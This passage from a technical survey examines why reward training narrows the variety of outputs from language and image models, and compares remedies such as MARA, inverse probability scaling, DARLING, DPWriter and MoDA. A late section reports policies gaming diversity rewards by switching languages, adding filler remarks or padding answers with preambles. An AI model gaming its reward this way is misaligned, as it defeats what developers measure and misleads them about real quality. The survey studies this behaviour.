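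It is also unclear how much of the fracturing the fixed target caused. NEAT's gradual growth of small networks may have helped organise the original skull's network, although NEAT also produced the bloated crescents. The order in which features appeared may matter too. Gradient descent's starting point also seems to make a difference. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can find well-organised solutions, but only for networks within a narrow range of depth and connectivity. If so, a fixed target makes fracturing likely but not inevitable. Good organisation appears to have practical benefits, as *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that it protects a network against losing what it has learned when it trains on something else.

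### Who decides what is new

A search without a goal still needs human judgement, because someone has to choose how to describe behaviour. According to *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012), this choice is the hardest part of novelty search.

Lehman and Stanley tested several ways of describing a robot's behavior in the hard maze. When they described each robot only by its distance from the exit, novelty search succeeded in 11 of 40 runs, compared with 39 for the original description. Distance alone treats two robots as the same even if they are in different parts of the maze, as long as they are equally far from the exit. A grid that distinguished only 16 end points still worked, though it took about three times as many evaluations. A description with 400 numbers, which tracked the robot's whole route, worked as well as the original.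 The amount of detail seems to matter less than whether the description distinguishes between different stepping stones.

Novelty search also depends on the maze being enclosed. When Lehman and Stanley opened the maze's outer wall, robots could wander off into empty space, where every spot is new. Novelty search then succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, though selecting for closeness to the goal succeeded in only 2. Story writing seems more like the open maze. A string of random words differs from every story in an archive, and so will the next string, so a search for novelty alone could keep collecting nonsense indefinitely.

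One remedy is a minimal criterion, a bar that every candidate must clear, with no extra reward for exceeding it. Lehman and Stanley take the idea from nature, where organisms must reproduce but can live in any way that lets them do so. For stories, the bar might be that the text makes sense, after which only novelty would count. This would keep the search from drifting into nonsense, but someone has to set the bar, and a strict one could exclude stepping stones just as a score does.

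Many researchers instead combine novelty with a score for progress. *Enhanced Optimization with Composite Objectives and Novelty Selection* (2018) describes several ways. A program can add the two, treat them as separate objectives, or search for novelty first and improve the results afterwards. It can also compare each candidate's score only with those of similar candidates. Such combinations have helped novelty search handle more complex tasks. When another researcher, Mouret, repeated the maze experiment, novelty alone found a solution fastest, but novelty plus the usual score found more exact solutions.

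These results count against abandoning objectives altogether, but Lehman and Stanley don't go that far. They deny that novelty search is simply better, and recommend using a score to refine a solution that is already roughly right. *Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) poses a more direct challenge, arguing that a search can solve deceptive problems using objectives, with no explicit mechanism to maintain diversity. If that holds widely, designers could overcome some deception by choosing different objectives, without rewarding novelty.

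### From a fixed target to a score for quality

A reward model for stories doesn't compare a draft with one particular story, so it could give high marks to a stepping stone that is good in its own right. In that respect it is closer to a Picbreeder visitor than to the score in Woolley and Stanley's targeted runs.

The walking robot is a better parallel. Scoring by distance rewards any gait that moves the robot, yet selecting for distance did worse than novelty search. A general score can therefore also be deceptive if early versions of a good idea perform badly.

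Picbreeder's own ratings give some sense of how much a general score would miss. Visitors could rate one another's pictures, and 763 pictures qualified as top-rated. Secretan and colleagues found that these had 0.37 top-rated offspring each on average, against 0.09 for pictures in general. The ratings were thus a useful guide to which pictures to breed from. But the same figure implies that only about 37% of the top-rated pictures had a top-rated parent. A program that bred only from the top-rated group would have cut off most of the paths by which people reached it, though it might have found others. (Many of the remaining parents may not have been unpopular. A picture needed three ratings to qualify, and the average picture got 1.37.)

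The case against a general score for quality is therefore much weaker than the case against a fixed target, and it depends on how early attempts score. Suppose that, with practice, the policy could write a story told from inside the lock that was better than any family tale about a lost key. Under GRPO, it gets that practice only if its first clumsy attempts score above their group's average. If they score below it, a more accurate reward model wouldn't help, because those attempts really are worse than a decent family tale.

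## The view that the usual training objective is at fault

Other researchers set aside the problem of clumsy first attempts and consider a simpler case, in which the policy already writes several good kinds of story but training still narrows it to one. They blame the training objective, which determines how a story's score changes the policy, rather than the scoring itself, and they think a different objective could preserve variety.

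### Why average reward gives no credit for variety

Without the KL penalty, the objective is the average reward. If a family tale and a comedy about the lost key both score 8, a policy that writes only family tales averages 8, and so does one that writes half of each. If the family tale scores 8.01, the best policy never writes the comedy. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) point out in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* that such an objective always has an optimal policy that gives the same output every time. Rewarding only the best of several attempts doesn't change this, as long as there is a single reward function.

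When several policies are equally good, the objective doesn't determine which of them training will reach. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that training drifts towards a single outcome. They analyse an idealised policy that has one adjustable number for each possible outcome and follows the exact gradient of the average reward. For any two outcomes $i$ and $j$,

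$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

where $p$ is an outcome's current probability and $a$ is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average. The factor $p$ gives common outcomes larger updates than rare ones.

Suppose a policy starts with 30% family tales and 20% comedies, which both earn a reward of 1, and 50% gibberish, which earns 0. By the time gibberish has fallen to 1%, this equation gives about 82% family tales and 17% comedies. The ratio of family tales to comedies has grown from 1.5 to nearly 5, even though both always earned the same reward. The drift slows as the gibberish disappears, but it never quite stops.

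Sinha and colleagues overstate their case when they say that collapse is unavoidable even with equal rewards. If every outcome earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and training doesn't change the model. The drift therefore requires some worse outcomes, though in practice there nearly always are some. A KL penalty also changes where training should end up.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

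Call the usual objective, average reward minus the KL penalty, $J(\pi)$. Since $r(y)$ equals $\beta\log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, its two terms combine into one sum:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

Now define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting gives $J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term is the same for every policy, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the best policy, and a perfect training method would reach it.

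GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare pairs of outputs under this formula, so that $Z$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}\;e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}.$$

In an example with just three stories about the lost key, the reference model writes a family tale with probability 0.90, a comedy with probability 0.09 and a story in letters with probability 0.01. If all three earn the same reward, the exponential is 1 and the probabilities don't change, whatever $\beta$ is, so weakening the penalty doesn't make the rarer stories more likely.

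If the family tale instead scores 0.1 higher than the other two stories, and $\beta$ is 0.05, its weight grows by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4, and its probability rises to 98.5%. The comedy falls to 1.3% and the story in letters to 0.15%. To become as likely as the family tale, the story in letters would have to outscore it by $\beta\log 90$, which is about $4.5\beta$, or 0.225 here.

So a low $\beta$ lets an excellent but rare story overtake a common one, but it also lets tiny differences in score decide the outcome. At $\beta$ = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, a score advantage of 0.1 multiplies a story's odds against another by more than $10^{43}$. A reward model for stories is surely not accurate enough to justify such odds.

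When answers earn equal rewards, the objective keeps whatever imbalance the reference model already had between them. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as collapse too, because the objective never spreads probability over equally good answers. But the objective adds no narrowing of its own here, so how serious this is depends on what earlier training did to the reference model.

### Adding raters' taste for familiar text

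The previous paragraphs took the scores as correct. Zhang and colleagues, who measured raters' bias towards familiar text, give a reason to think they aren't. Suppose a reward model adds $b\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ to the score a story deserves, with $b$ above zero. Putting that into the formula for the best policy gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\,1+b/\beta}\;e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $r$ is now the deserved score. The bias raises the reference probabilities to a power above one, which makes common stories more common. If $b$ and $\beta$ are both 0.05, the power is two, and three equally good stories go from 90%, 9% and 1% to 99%, 1% and 0.01%. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.01 makes the power six, and even the comedy appears only about once in a million stories.

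Zhang and colleagues' estimate of 0.57 can't directly replace $b$, because they measured the average log-probability per token. If a reward model copied that bias exactly, the power for a 500-token story at $\beta$ = 0.05 would be only about 1.02. Even a power this close to 1 can still matter. If two stories of that length differ by 0.1 in average log-probability, they differ by 50 in total log-probability, and the bias would triple the more familiar story's odds.

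Some developers add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability. GX-Chen and colleagues show that a bonus of weight $\eta$ changes the power on the reference probabilities to $\beta/(\beta+\eta)$, which is below one. With equal rewards and $\eta$ equal to $\beta$, the three stories would end up at about 70%, 22% and 7%. But GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues object that the bonus favors bad outputs as much as good ones. There are also far more ways to write nonsense than to write a good story.

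### Nonzero probability is not diversity

The same formula appears in an argument that a KL penalty *prevents* mode collapse. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, trained one model to produce subtle mathematical errors and another to catch them. In an appendix, they prove that the error-producing model's best policy gives every output some probability. If $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ is above zero, then so is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, because an exponential is always positive. They conclude that the model cannot collapse to a deterministic policy.

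The proof is correct, but diversity depends on how probability is shared among outputs, and the proof doesn't put any useful lower limit on an output's share. In the example with an edge of 0.1, the story in letters still has a positive probability, but it appears once in 675 stories instead of once in 100, and the chance that two stories are the same rises from 82% to 97%. At $\beta$ = 0.001, its probability is still positive, but nobody would ever see it. Juneja and colleagues also note that the policy concentrates on the highest scores as the penalty weakens.

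A different penalty might spread probability better. The usual KL penalty averages over the policy's outputs. The "forward" version, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, averages over the reference model's outputs, so it heavily penalizes a policy that drops something the reference model often writes. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), who study training on tasks with checkable answers, argue that researchers have neglected such alternatives. But GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the choice of penalty matters less than the rewards and the penalty's weight, $\beta$. They show that the best policy under the forward penalty is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)/(\Lambda - r(y))$, where $\Lambda$ is a constant above the highest reward.

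In the example with $\beta$ = 0.05, this puts the family tale at 96.6% instead of 98.5%, which supports GX-Chen and colleagues. At $\beta$ = 0.001 the difference is much larger. The other two stories together keep about 0.1%, compared with less than one part in $10^{44}$ under the usual penalty. A reader would hardly notice that difference, but it would matter if a search had to find rare stories again later.

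### How well the formula describes real training

In a toy problem with 100 possible outputs, GX-Chen and colleagues set up two peaks, a common one with reward 0.75 and a rarer one with reward 1. The formula predicts that the best policy switches from the common peak to the rarer one when $\beta$ falls below about 0.13. The trained policies switched as $\beta$ fell from 0.15 to 0.10.

They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to pick 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number. With the ordinary objective, all but one run collapsed to a single answer, usually 1, which the model already favoured. The formula doesn't fully explain this. With equal rewards, the best policy should keep the reference model's odds and never settle on 2, yet a few runs apparently did. The feedback loop that Sinha and colleagues describe, set off by chance early in training, seems a better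 explanation.

Practice differs from the formula in other ways. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) note in *A Comedy of Estimators* that GRPO's usual way of computing the penalty gives biased gradients, so it doesn't optimise the intended objective. Developers may also stop training long before it reaches the optimum. And the theory doesn't cover fine-tuning on example answers, which has no reward to maximise and accounted for the largest losses of diversity in Karouzos and colleagues' comparison.

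### Making good outputs equally probable

If the formula gives the wrong policy, one can work backwards from the policy one wants. GX-Chen and colleagues do this with Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, or MARA. The developer sets a threshold above which a story counts as good. In each batch, the program finds the good story $z$ that the reference model was most likely to write, and replaces the reward of every good story $y$ with

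$$r(z) + \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

Stories below the threshold keep their old rewards. If the three stories all earn 1 and $\beta$ is 0.05, the family tale still gets 1, the comedy gets 1.115 and the story in letters gets 1.225. These bonuses exactly cancel the differences in the reference model's probabilities, so the best policy writes each story a third of the time.

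In the test with the numbers 1 and 2, many MARA runs gave both answers about equally often. GX-Chen and colleagues also used a reward model to train Qwen3-1.7B on real chatbot conversations, then tested it on creative questions. The table gives some of the results, with standard errors of about 0.1 for the score, 0.25 for the number of distinct answers and 0.01 for diversity of meaning, which they measured with embeddings.

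| Training | Score from a second reward model | Distinct answers | Diversity of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| MARA, usual penalty | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward penalty | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

MARA did well on quality, but the evidence that it improved diversity is weak. With the usual penalty, its gain over GRPO in distinct answers is well within the error, and with the forward penalty the gain is suggestive at best. Diversity of meaning fell below the untrained model's under every method. GRPO also hardly reduced the number of distinct answers, so MARA had little loss to reverse there.

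Part of the problem may be that MARA never compares outputs with each other. It makes individual texts equally probable, so if there are a thousand good family tales for every good story told in letters, nearly all the stories will still be family tales. The drug design results fit this. In one of the two tasks, MARA found slightly more distinct high-scoring molecules than the standard method (6,834 against 6,569), but its molecules covered only 59 structurally different groups, compared with 67 for the standard method. Elsewhere the two methods covered about the same number of groups.

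MARA also relies heavily on the reward model at the threshold. It treats everything above the line as equally good, and gives the largest bonus to whatever the reference model found least likely. If a strange and bad story gets past the reward model, MARA will promote it. (*SAGE*, a method for reasoning tasks, reshapes the reference model instead of the rewards.)

### Dividing the reward by frequency

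Sinha and colleagues' own remedy, inverse probability scaling, removes the feedback loop by dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability. In their idealised setting, the policy then settles at

$$p_i = \frac{r_i}{\sum_k r_k}.$$

If family tales earn 8, comedies 5, ghost stories 4 and stories in letters 3, the final mix is 40%, 25%, 20% and 15%, respectively. Under the usual objective, with $\beta$ at 1 and a starting mix of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, about 95% of the stories would be family tales.

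The method changes the update rule. If the average of $r/p$ were the objective, the probabilities would cancel and every policy would score the same. The program therefore treats the $p$ in the denominator as a constant when it computes the gradient. This gives the same update as maximising $\sum_i r_i\log p_i$, a sum that falls without limit as any rewarded outcome's probability approaches zero.

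To use this in GRPO, the program estimates an outcome's probability as its share of the group. The earlier group of four had two family tales that scored 9 and 7, a comedy that scored 5 and a story in letters that scored 3. Family tales make up half the group, so the program doubles their scores to 18 and 14, and multiplies the others by four to get 20 and 12. The advantages become +0.63 and −0.63 for the family tales, +1.26 for the comedy and −1.26 for the story in letters. The second family tale no longer gets credit for repeating the first, but the story in letters still has the lowest advantage.

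Sinha and colleagues tested the method on puzzles with many valid answers, using a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. The model found 44% of the valid answers for causal graphs, compared with 16% under GRPO. The share rose from 32% to 90% for block structures and from 10% to 61% for logical expressions. The 44% is from the best of 15 settings, but even the worst setting reached 17.6%, slightly more than GRPO. The method also found more good molecules in drug design.

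These are large gains, but in the puzzles a program could compare each answer with a complete list of correct ones, so the reward was never wrong and duplicate answers were obvious. Sinha and colleagues didn't test creative writing, where neither is true. Two stories in a group are unlikely to match word for word, so each would count as a quarter of a group of four, and the method would change nothing unless the stories were first sorted into kinds.

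Another problem is that the zero point of the scores is arbitrary, because a reward model trained on comparisons learns only the difference between two stories' scores. Adding 100 to every score doesn't change the best policy under the usual objective, but under this one it would turn the 40-25-20-15 mix into almost exactly a quarter of each.

### Using similarity instead of exact repeats

Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Aware Reward Scaling*, replace the count of identical outcomes with a measure of how crowded an output's surroundings are. They represent each output by an embedding $y_i$ and calculate

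$$\rho_i = \sum_{j=1}^{G}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|y_i-y_j\|^2}{2h^2}\right), \qquad \tilde r_i = \frac{r_i}{\rho_i}$$

for each group of $G$ outputs. An output far from all the others has a density $\rho$ of about 1, and one with a near-twin has a density of about 2. If the two family tales are near-twins and the other two stories are far away, the scores of 9, 7, 5 and 3 become 4.5, 3.5, 5 and 3. GRPO then gives the same advantages as before, without anyone having to label the stories.

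The developer chooses $h$, which sets how close two outputs must be to count as similar. The method has no effect if $h is so small that no outputs count as similar, or so large that they all do. The developer therefore has to decide whether two family stories with different endings are similar, and the answer also depends on the embedding.

Shekhawat and colleagues first tested the method on a navigation problem with four equally high peaks of reward. With GRPO, every run of the trained policy went to the same peak, while density scaling sent between 23.6% and 25.8% of runs to each. Average reward was 6.96 with GRPO and 4.59 with density scaling. The lower average is by design, because a policy that samples in proportion to reward must also visit the slopes, while GRPO's policy stayed close to the top of one peak.

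Their second test is closer to creative work. A language model rewrites a user's prompt, and a fixed image generator draws the result. The reward scores how well the image matches the original prompt and, in some runs, its visual appeal. Shekhawat and colleagues report that, across several datasets and models, the images and prompts were more varied and the images matched the original prompt well. They measured variety by the distance between images in the embedding space of DINOv2, an image model. This is better evidence about creativity than the puzzles, but it still relies on automatic scores for both quality and variety.

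### Many reward functions instead of one

GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (the first author also led the work on MARA) think variety should come from uncertainty about what people want. Someone who asks for a story about a lost key hasn't said whether they would like a comedy. Their method, ROSA, uses a probability distribution over reward functions, which could represent different readers or different guesses about one reader. The policy writes a set of $n$ stories, and the objective is

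$$\mathbb{E}_{y_1,\dots,y_n\sim\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\rho}\Big[\max_{i} R(y_i)\Big]$$

where $\rho$ is now the distribution over reward functions $R$. Each reader thus judges the set by the story they like best.

If 60% of readers want only a family tale and 40% want only a comedy, a policy that maximises average reward writes only family tales. With sets of two stories, the best policy under ROSA writes 60% family tales and 40% comedies, because a second family tale adds nothing for a reader who already has one. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues prove that when every reward function has its own single favourite and all are equally likely, the best policy divides its output equally among the favourites, for any set size $n$ of two or more.

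Real readers have less exclusive tastes, which makes the set size $n$ matter a great deal. Suppose half the readers want a family tale and half want a comedy. Each reader scores their favourite 1 and the other 0, but everyone gives a bland family comedy 0.9. With sets of two, the best policy writes the bland story 80% of the time. With sets of ten, it does so only about 12% of the time, because the set will almost always include each reader's favourite. If the sets are too small, ROSA can therefore still produce something like the average story that Thennal and Hatzel suspect language models write.

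GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues tested ROSA on small illustrative problems and on reasoning by large language models. They mention creative output as a reason for the method, but their results don't show whether it would make stories more varied. ROSA depends less than MARA, inverse probability scaling or density scaling on any one score being right, because errors that differ between reward functions can partly cancel out. It offers much less protection against errors that the reward functions share. If a developer trained ten reward models on ratings from people who all preferred familiar text, the models might score comedies and ghost stories differently but still all score the story told from inside the lock too low.

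## Rewards that pay for diversity as well as quality

Few of the repairs described so far have had a serious test on stories. Since 2025, researchers have tried a more direct repair on stories, jokes and pictures. They measure how much each answer differs from the others in its group and reward the difference. The easiest way to make an answer different is to make it worse, so much depends on how the developer combines the scores for difference and quality.

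### Three ways to combine the scores

Suppose the policy writes four stories about the lost key. Two are competent but very similar family stories, the third is a good story told in letters, and the fourth is a muddled one about a submarine. The table lists each story's scores for quality and for difference from the rest of the group, followed by three possible rewards. The gated sum adds difference to quality only for stories with a quality score of at least 0.5. The figures in brackets are the reward minus the group's average, and training makes a story more likely when this figure is positive.

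| Story | Quality | Difference | Quality alone | Product | Gated sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family tale | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 (+0.175) | 0.08 (−0.11) | 0.9 (+0.075) |
| Family tale | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 (+0.175) | 0.08 (−0.11) | 0.9 (+0.075) |
| Story in letters | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 (+0.075) | 0.42 (+0.23) | 1.3 (+0.475) |
| Muddle | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 (−0.425) | 0.18 (−0.01) | 0.2 (−0.625) |

Quality alone ranks both family tales above the story in letters. The product puts the story in letters first, but it ranks the muddle above the two family tales, so training would push down two decent stories and leave the muddle almost untouched. The gated sum puts the story in letters first and the muddle last. Without the gate, the muddle would score 1.1, more than either family tale. If difference also had ten times the weight in that ungated sum, the muddle would come first, with 9.2 against 6.7 for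 the story in letters.

The product also depends on the quality scale's zero point, which is arbitrary. The muddle ranks first if the developer adds 1 to every quality score and last if the developer subtracts 0.5. The choice of zero point can therefore matter as much as the choice of formula.

A gate has its own weakness, because the reward jumps abruptly at the quality threshold. A story with a difference of 0.9 earns 0.49 if its quality is 0.49, and 1.41 if its quality is 0.51. Near the threshold, a tiny error in the reward model can determine whether training promotes a strange story or suppresses it.

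### Rare answers and distinct meanings

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies a quality threshold when selecting training data instead of in the reward. In this method, called DivPO, the model writes several answers to a prompt, and a reward model sorts them into those above the threshold and those below it. DivPO then pairs the most unusual answer from the upper set with the most ordinary one from the lower set, and trains the model to prefer the first.

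With a threshold of 0.5, the preferred story would be the one told in letters. The rejected story would be the muddled one because, although it is unusual, it is the only one below the threshold. The family tales would drop out of the data, whereas preference training that treats the highest-scoring answer as the preferred one would have reinforced one of them.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, present DARLING, a method that multiplies each answer's quality score by a difference score. It uses a classifier trained on human annotations to determine whether two answers mean essentially the same thing. An answer's difference score is the share of the other answers that don't match it. Suppose two of four jokes about programming rely on the double meaning of "bug", and the other two match none of the others. The two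 "bug" jokes each differ from two of the other three, so they score 2/3, while the remaining jokes score 1. DARLING then trains the policy on the product of the two scores using GRPO, but without the division by the standard deviation.

The model was an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on 10,000 chatbot prompts. In the table, the number of distinct answers comes from NoveltyBench, which measures how many different answers a model gives to one prompt. The win rate is for general requests, judged by GPT-4o. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the creative writing, which has an Elo-style rating like those used in chess.

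| Training | Distinct answers | Win rate | Creative writing rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.28 | 31.9% | 636 |
| GRPO on quality alone | 2.08 | 48.7% | 659 |
| DivPO | 4.34 | 43.5% | 639 |
| DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% | 905 |

Training with GRPO on quality alone removed about 60% of the distinct answers. DivPO kept most of them but lost some quality, while DARLING kept them all and the judges rated its answers best. In a 70-billion-parameter model, the number of distinct answers fell from 2.95 to 2.31 with GRPO and rose to 4.26 with DARLING. DARLING scored lower than GRPO on only one quality measure, a set of hard general prompts (31.1% against 33.9%), where the margins of error overlap.

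These results are impressive, but none of the quality judgments came from people. DARLING's diversity scores may also be slightly too high, because its classifier learned from the same human annotations as the one in NoveltyBench.

Multiplying the two scores seems to matter less than the example might suggest. When Li, Zhang and colleagues put both scores on a common scale and added them instead, the model gave 5.23 distinct answers, nearly as many as with multiplication. Dividing by the standard deviation mattered much more. DARLING gave only 3.35 distinct answers with that step, which they attribute to the noise it magnifies.

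### Branching at the plan

A diversity reward can only favor some of the stories that the policy happens to write. *DPWriter* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore also makes the policy write more varied stories during training. The policy first learns to plan each piece in five parts: goal and audience, information and point of view, structure, style, and presentation. After planning, it reasons about the plan and writes the text.

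During reward training, the program samples many versions of the first part and keeps the eight that differ most. For each later part, it samples at least 16 continuations of each plan and keeps one per plan, again choosing for variety. Eight different plans then lead to eight finished stories. Each story's reward is

$$r = (1-\lambda)\,q + \lambda\,q\,d$$

where $q$ is its quality, $d$ is the number of word sequences that appear in no other story of the group, divided by the story's length and rescaled, and $\lambda$ sets how much diversity counts. Below a quality threshold, $\lambda$ is zero.

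With this gate, a dull story can lose reward by becoming good enough to pass. If $\lambda$ and the threshold are both 0.5, a family tale from the example would earn 0.44, while a story with a quality of 0.49 would fall below the gate and earn the full 0.49.

Even so, DPWriter worked fairly well on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Before reward training, the model's diversity on a set of writing tasks was 10.99, measured by the distance between embeddings. GRPO cut it to 9.07, while DPWriter cut it only to 10.45. Quality, as scored by Claude Sonnet 4, rose from 6.04 to 6.32 with GRPO and to 6.43 with DPWriter. DPWriter prevented most of the diversity loss seen with GRPO, but it didn't make the model more diverse than it was before training.

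Most of the benefit came from the diversity reward, since diversity was 9.19 without it and 10.05 without branching. With a small Llama model, DPWriter and GRPO had nearly equal diversity on this measure (12.03 and 12.01), although model judges preferred DPWriter's writing.

Methods tend to do best in the papers that introduce them. In tests by Cao and colleagues, DARLING left the Qwen model slightly less diverse than ordinary GRPO did. With Llama, on the same writing tasks, it did clearly worse than GRPO in both quality and diversity. These weaker results could reflect different training data and settings, or different measures of diversity. Either way, there isn't yet a reliable ranking of these methods.

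### Numbered roles and a moving gate

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduced MoDA, which trains one model to answer differently depending on a role number. The model writes six answers to each prompt, one for each role from 1 to 6, with the role number given at the start of its instructions. The roles have no descriptions, so any specialisation has to come from training. If the user leaves out the role, the model answers in its standard way, which is useful when a question has only one right answer.

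The reward for answer $i$ is

$$r_i = r_{\mathrm{qual}} + 100\,g_i\,d_i + \text{penalties}, \qquad d_i = \min_{j\neq i}\frac{1-\cos(e_i,e_j)}{2}$$

where $e_i$ is the answer's embedding, $\cos$ is the similarity of two embeddings, and $g_i$ is 1 if the answer passes the quality gate and 0 otherwise. The quality term $r_{\mathrm{qual}}$ is positive above the gate and negative below it. It levels off for very good answers, so once an answer has passed the gate, being different can easily count for more than being better.

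The distance $d_i$ measures how far an answer is from the nearest other answer. If two roles write near-copies, both get almost no diversity reward, however far they are from the other four answers. If $d_i$ were the average distance instead, the two copies could still score well because they differ from the other four.

The gate varies by prompt. Before training, the reference model answers each prompt five times, and a reward model scores the answers. The threshold is

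$$\tau = s_{\min} + \alpha\,(s_{\max}-\bar{s})$$

where $s_{\min}$, $s_{\max}$ and $\bar{s}$ are the lowest, highest and average of the five scores. If the scores are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the threshold is 3. An answer can therefore pass even if it is worse than the reference model's typical answer. The gate keeps out rubbish but doesn't demand excellence.

The penalties apply to answers that are too long, in the wrong language or badly formatted, including those that mention the role number.

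When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different shades, while the original model, Qwen3-8B, gave 18. On 100 open-ended prompts that were not in the training data, the average distance between the trained model's answers was 0.482, compared with 0.274 for DivPO and 0.132 for the original model. Telling the original model its role number without training it raised its score only to 0.145, so training accounts for nearly all of the gain.

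The quality of the varied answers is harder to judge. The paper measures quality for those 100 prompts by average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, which rose from 62.9% to 73.2%. But the benchmarks cover areas such as arithmetic and general knowledge, and the model took them without being given a role. The rise shows that training did not damage the model's other abilities, but it does not show that the answers to the 100 prompts were good.

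Automatic scores for the actual answers are available on three other tasks, and they are mixed. Quality rose from 4.58 to 5.47 on NoveltyBench, but fell from 4.03 to 3.80 for scientific hypotheses and from 4.25 to 3.96 for predictions of future papers. (The last task rewards similarity to the paper that scientists actually wrote, which is a strange thing to ask of a varied set of predictions.)

When the model could reason before answering, the average distance on the open-ended prompts reached 0.909, while quality on NoveltyBench fell from 4.90 to 3.39. A distance of 0.909 means an average similarity of about 0.09, lower than Jiang and colleagues found even for random pairs of answers, mostly to different requests. This suggests that some of the answers had little to do with the question, though the comparison is loose because different embedding models can give different numbers.

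The paper's examples give a similar impression. When asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. The six roles named six different books, but four titles contained "Night" or "Midnight", and one of those was a Michael Connelly thriller that probably isn't on many such lists. One role gave a second move for White when asked for a reply to the chess opening 1. b3.

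### The same problem in pictures

*DiverseGRPO* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that reward training also narrows what image models produce. After GRPO, a request for a photo of a cute young woman produced nearly the same expression and camera angle every time. To counter this, the method groups the images for each caption into clusters using DreamSim, a model that predicts how similar people find two images. Each image gets a bonus of $\sqrt{N/n}$, where $N$ is the number of images and $n$ is the size of the image's cluster. If six of eight elephants face the camera and two stand side-on, each image in the first group gets a bonus of about 1.15 and each in the second gets 2. The program multiplies the bonus by 0.7 and adds it to the quality score, with no gate.

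Liu and colleagues also changed the KL penalty. These image models start from random noise and remove it in steps. When they made several images share their early steps, the images came out much more alike, and the first third of the steps accounted for about 66% of the change in diversity. The usual penalty is weakest in those steps because its formula divides by the amount of noise. They replaced it with a penalty that applies at full strength in the first four steps and not at all afterwards.

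The images were 14% to 19% further apart than with ordinary GRPO, and every automatic judge of quality scored them slightly higher. Diversity still declined during training, but more slowly. However, DreamSim supplied both the reward and the measure of how far apart the images were. Liu and colleagues also left the KL penalty out of the baseline because it slows the improvement in quality, so a conventional penalty might have achieved part of the gain. They did not ask people to compare the images.

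### How policies exploit a reward for difference

A policy can hack a diversity score as well as a quality score. Li, Zhang and colleagues tried replacing their classifier with a measure that needs less compute, the share of an answer's four-word sequences that appear in no other answer. On mathematics problems, the policy learned to raise this share by switching to another language or adding remarks about how hard the problem was. An answer in a language that none of the others use gets the maximum score, even if it makes the same argument. Accuracy fell slightly below that of ordinary GRPO.

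On writing tasks, the same measure did not obviously harm quality, but the model gave only 3.59 distinct answers, compared with 5.49 with the classifier. DPWriter's diversity term also counts unique word sequences. Only its threshold and the multiplication by quality discourage the language trick.

MoDA needed an explicit penalty for switching languages, which had to be at least a hundred times stronger for GLM-4-9B than for the other models. GLM-4-9B also learned to pad its answers with preambles, because the reward model for quality gave long answers higher scores. Removing the preambles raised its NoveltyBench quality score from 2.74 to 3.30, still below the original model's 4.14, so padding explains only part of the loss.

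The clearest evidence for gates comes from a version of MoDA without one. This version simply added quality and diversity, with ten times the weight on diversity, and its answers were almost completely unlike one another (a diversity score of 0.976). But its benchmark accuracy when it answered in its roles dropped to 5.7%. With the gate, accuracy was 71.6% even with a weight of 100 on diversity, though diversity rose much less, to 0.257. This test used a shorter training run than the main one.

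These defences mostly block tricks that somebody has already noticed. A fluent story that ignores half the prompt might still pass a reward model's gate, and none of the listed penalties would catch it.

### Widening the range before the reward

*Forty Shades of Blue* acknowledges that MoDA's diversity is limited by what the original model can produce. Two other methods start by changing what the model produces, and both have the advantage of human ratings of their results.

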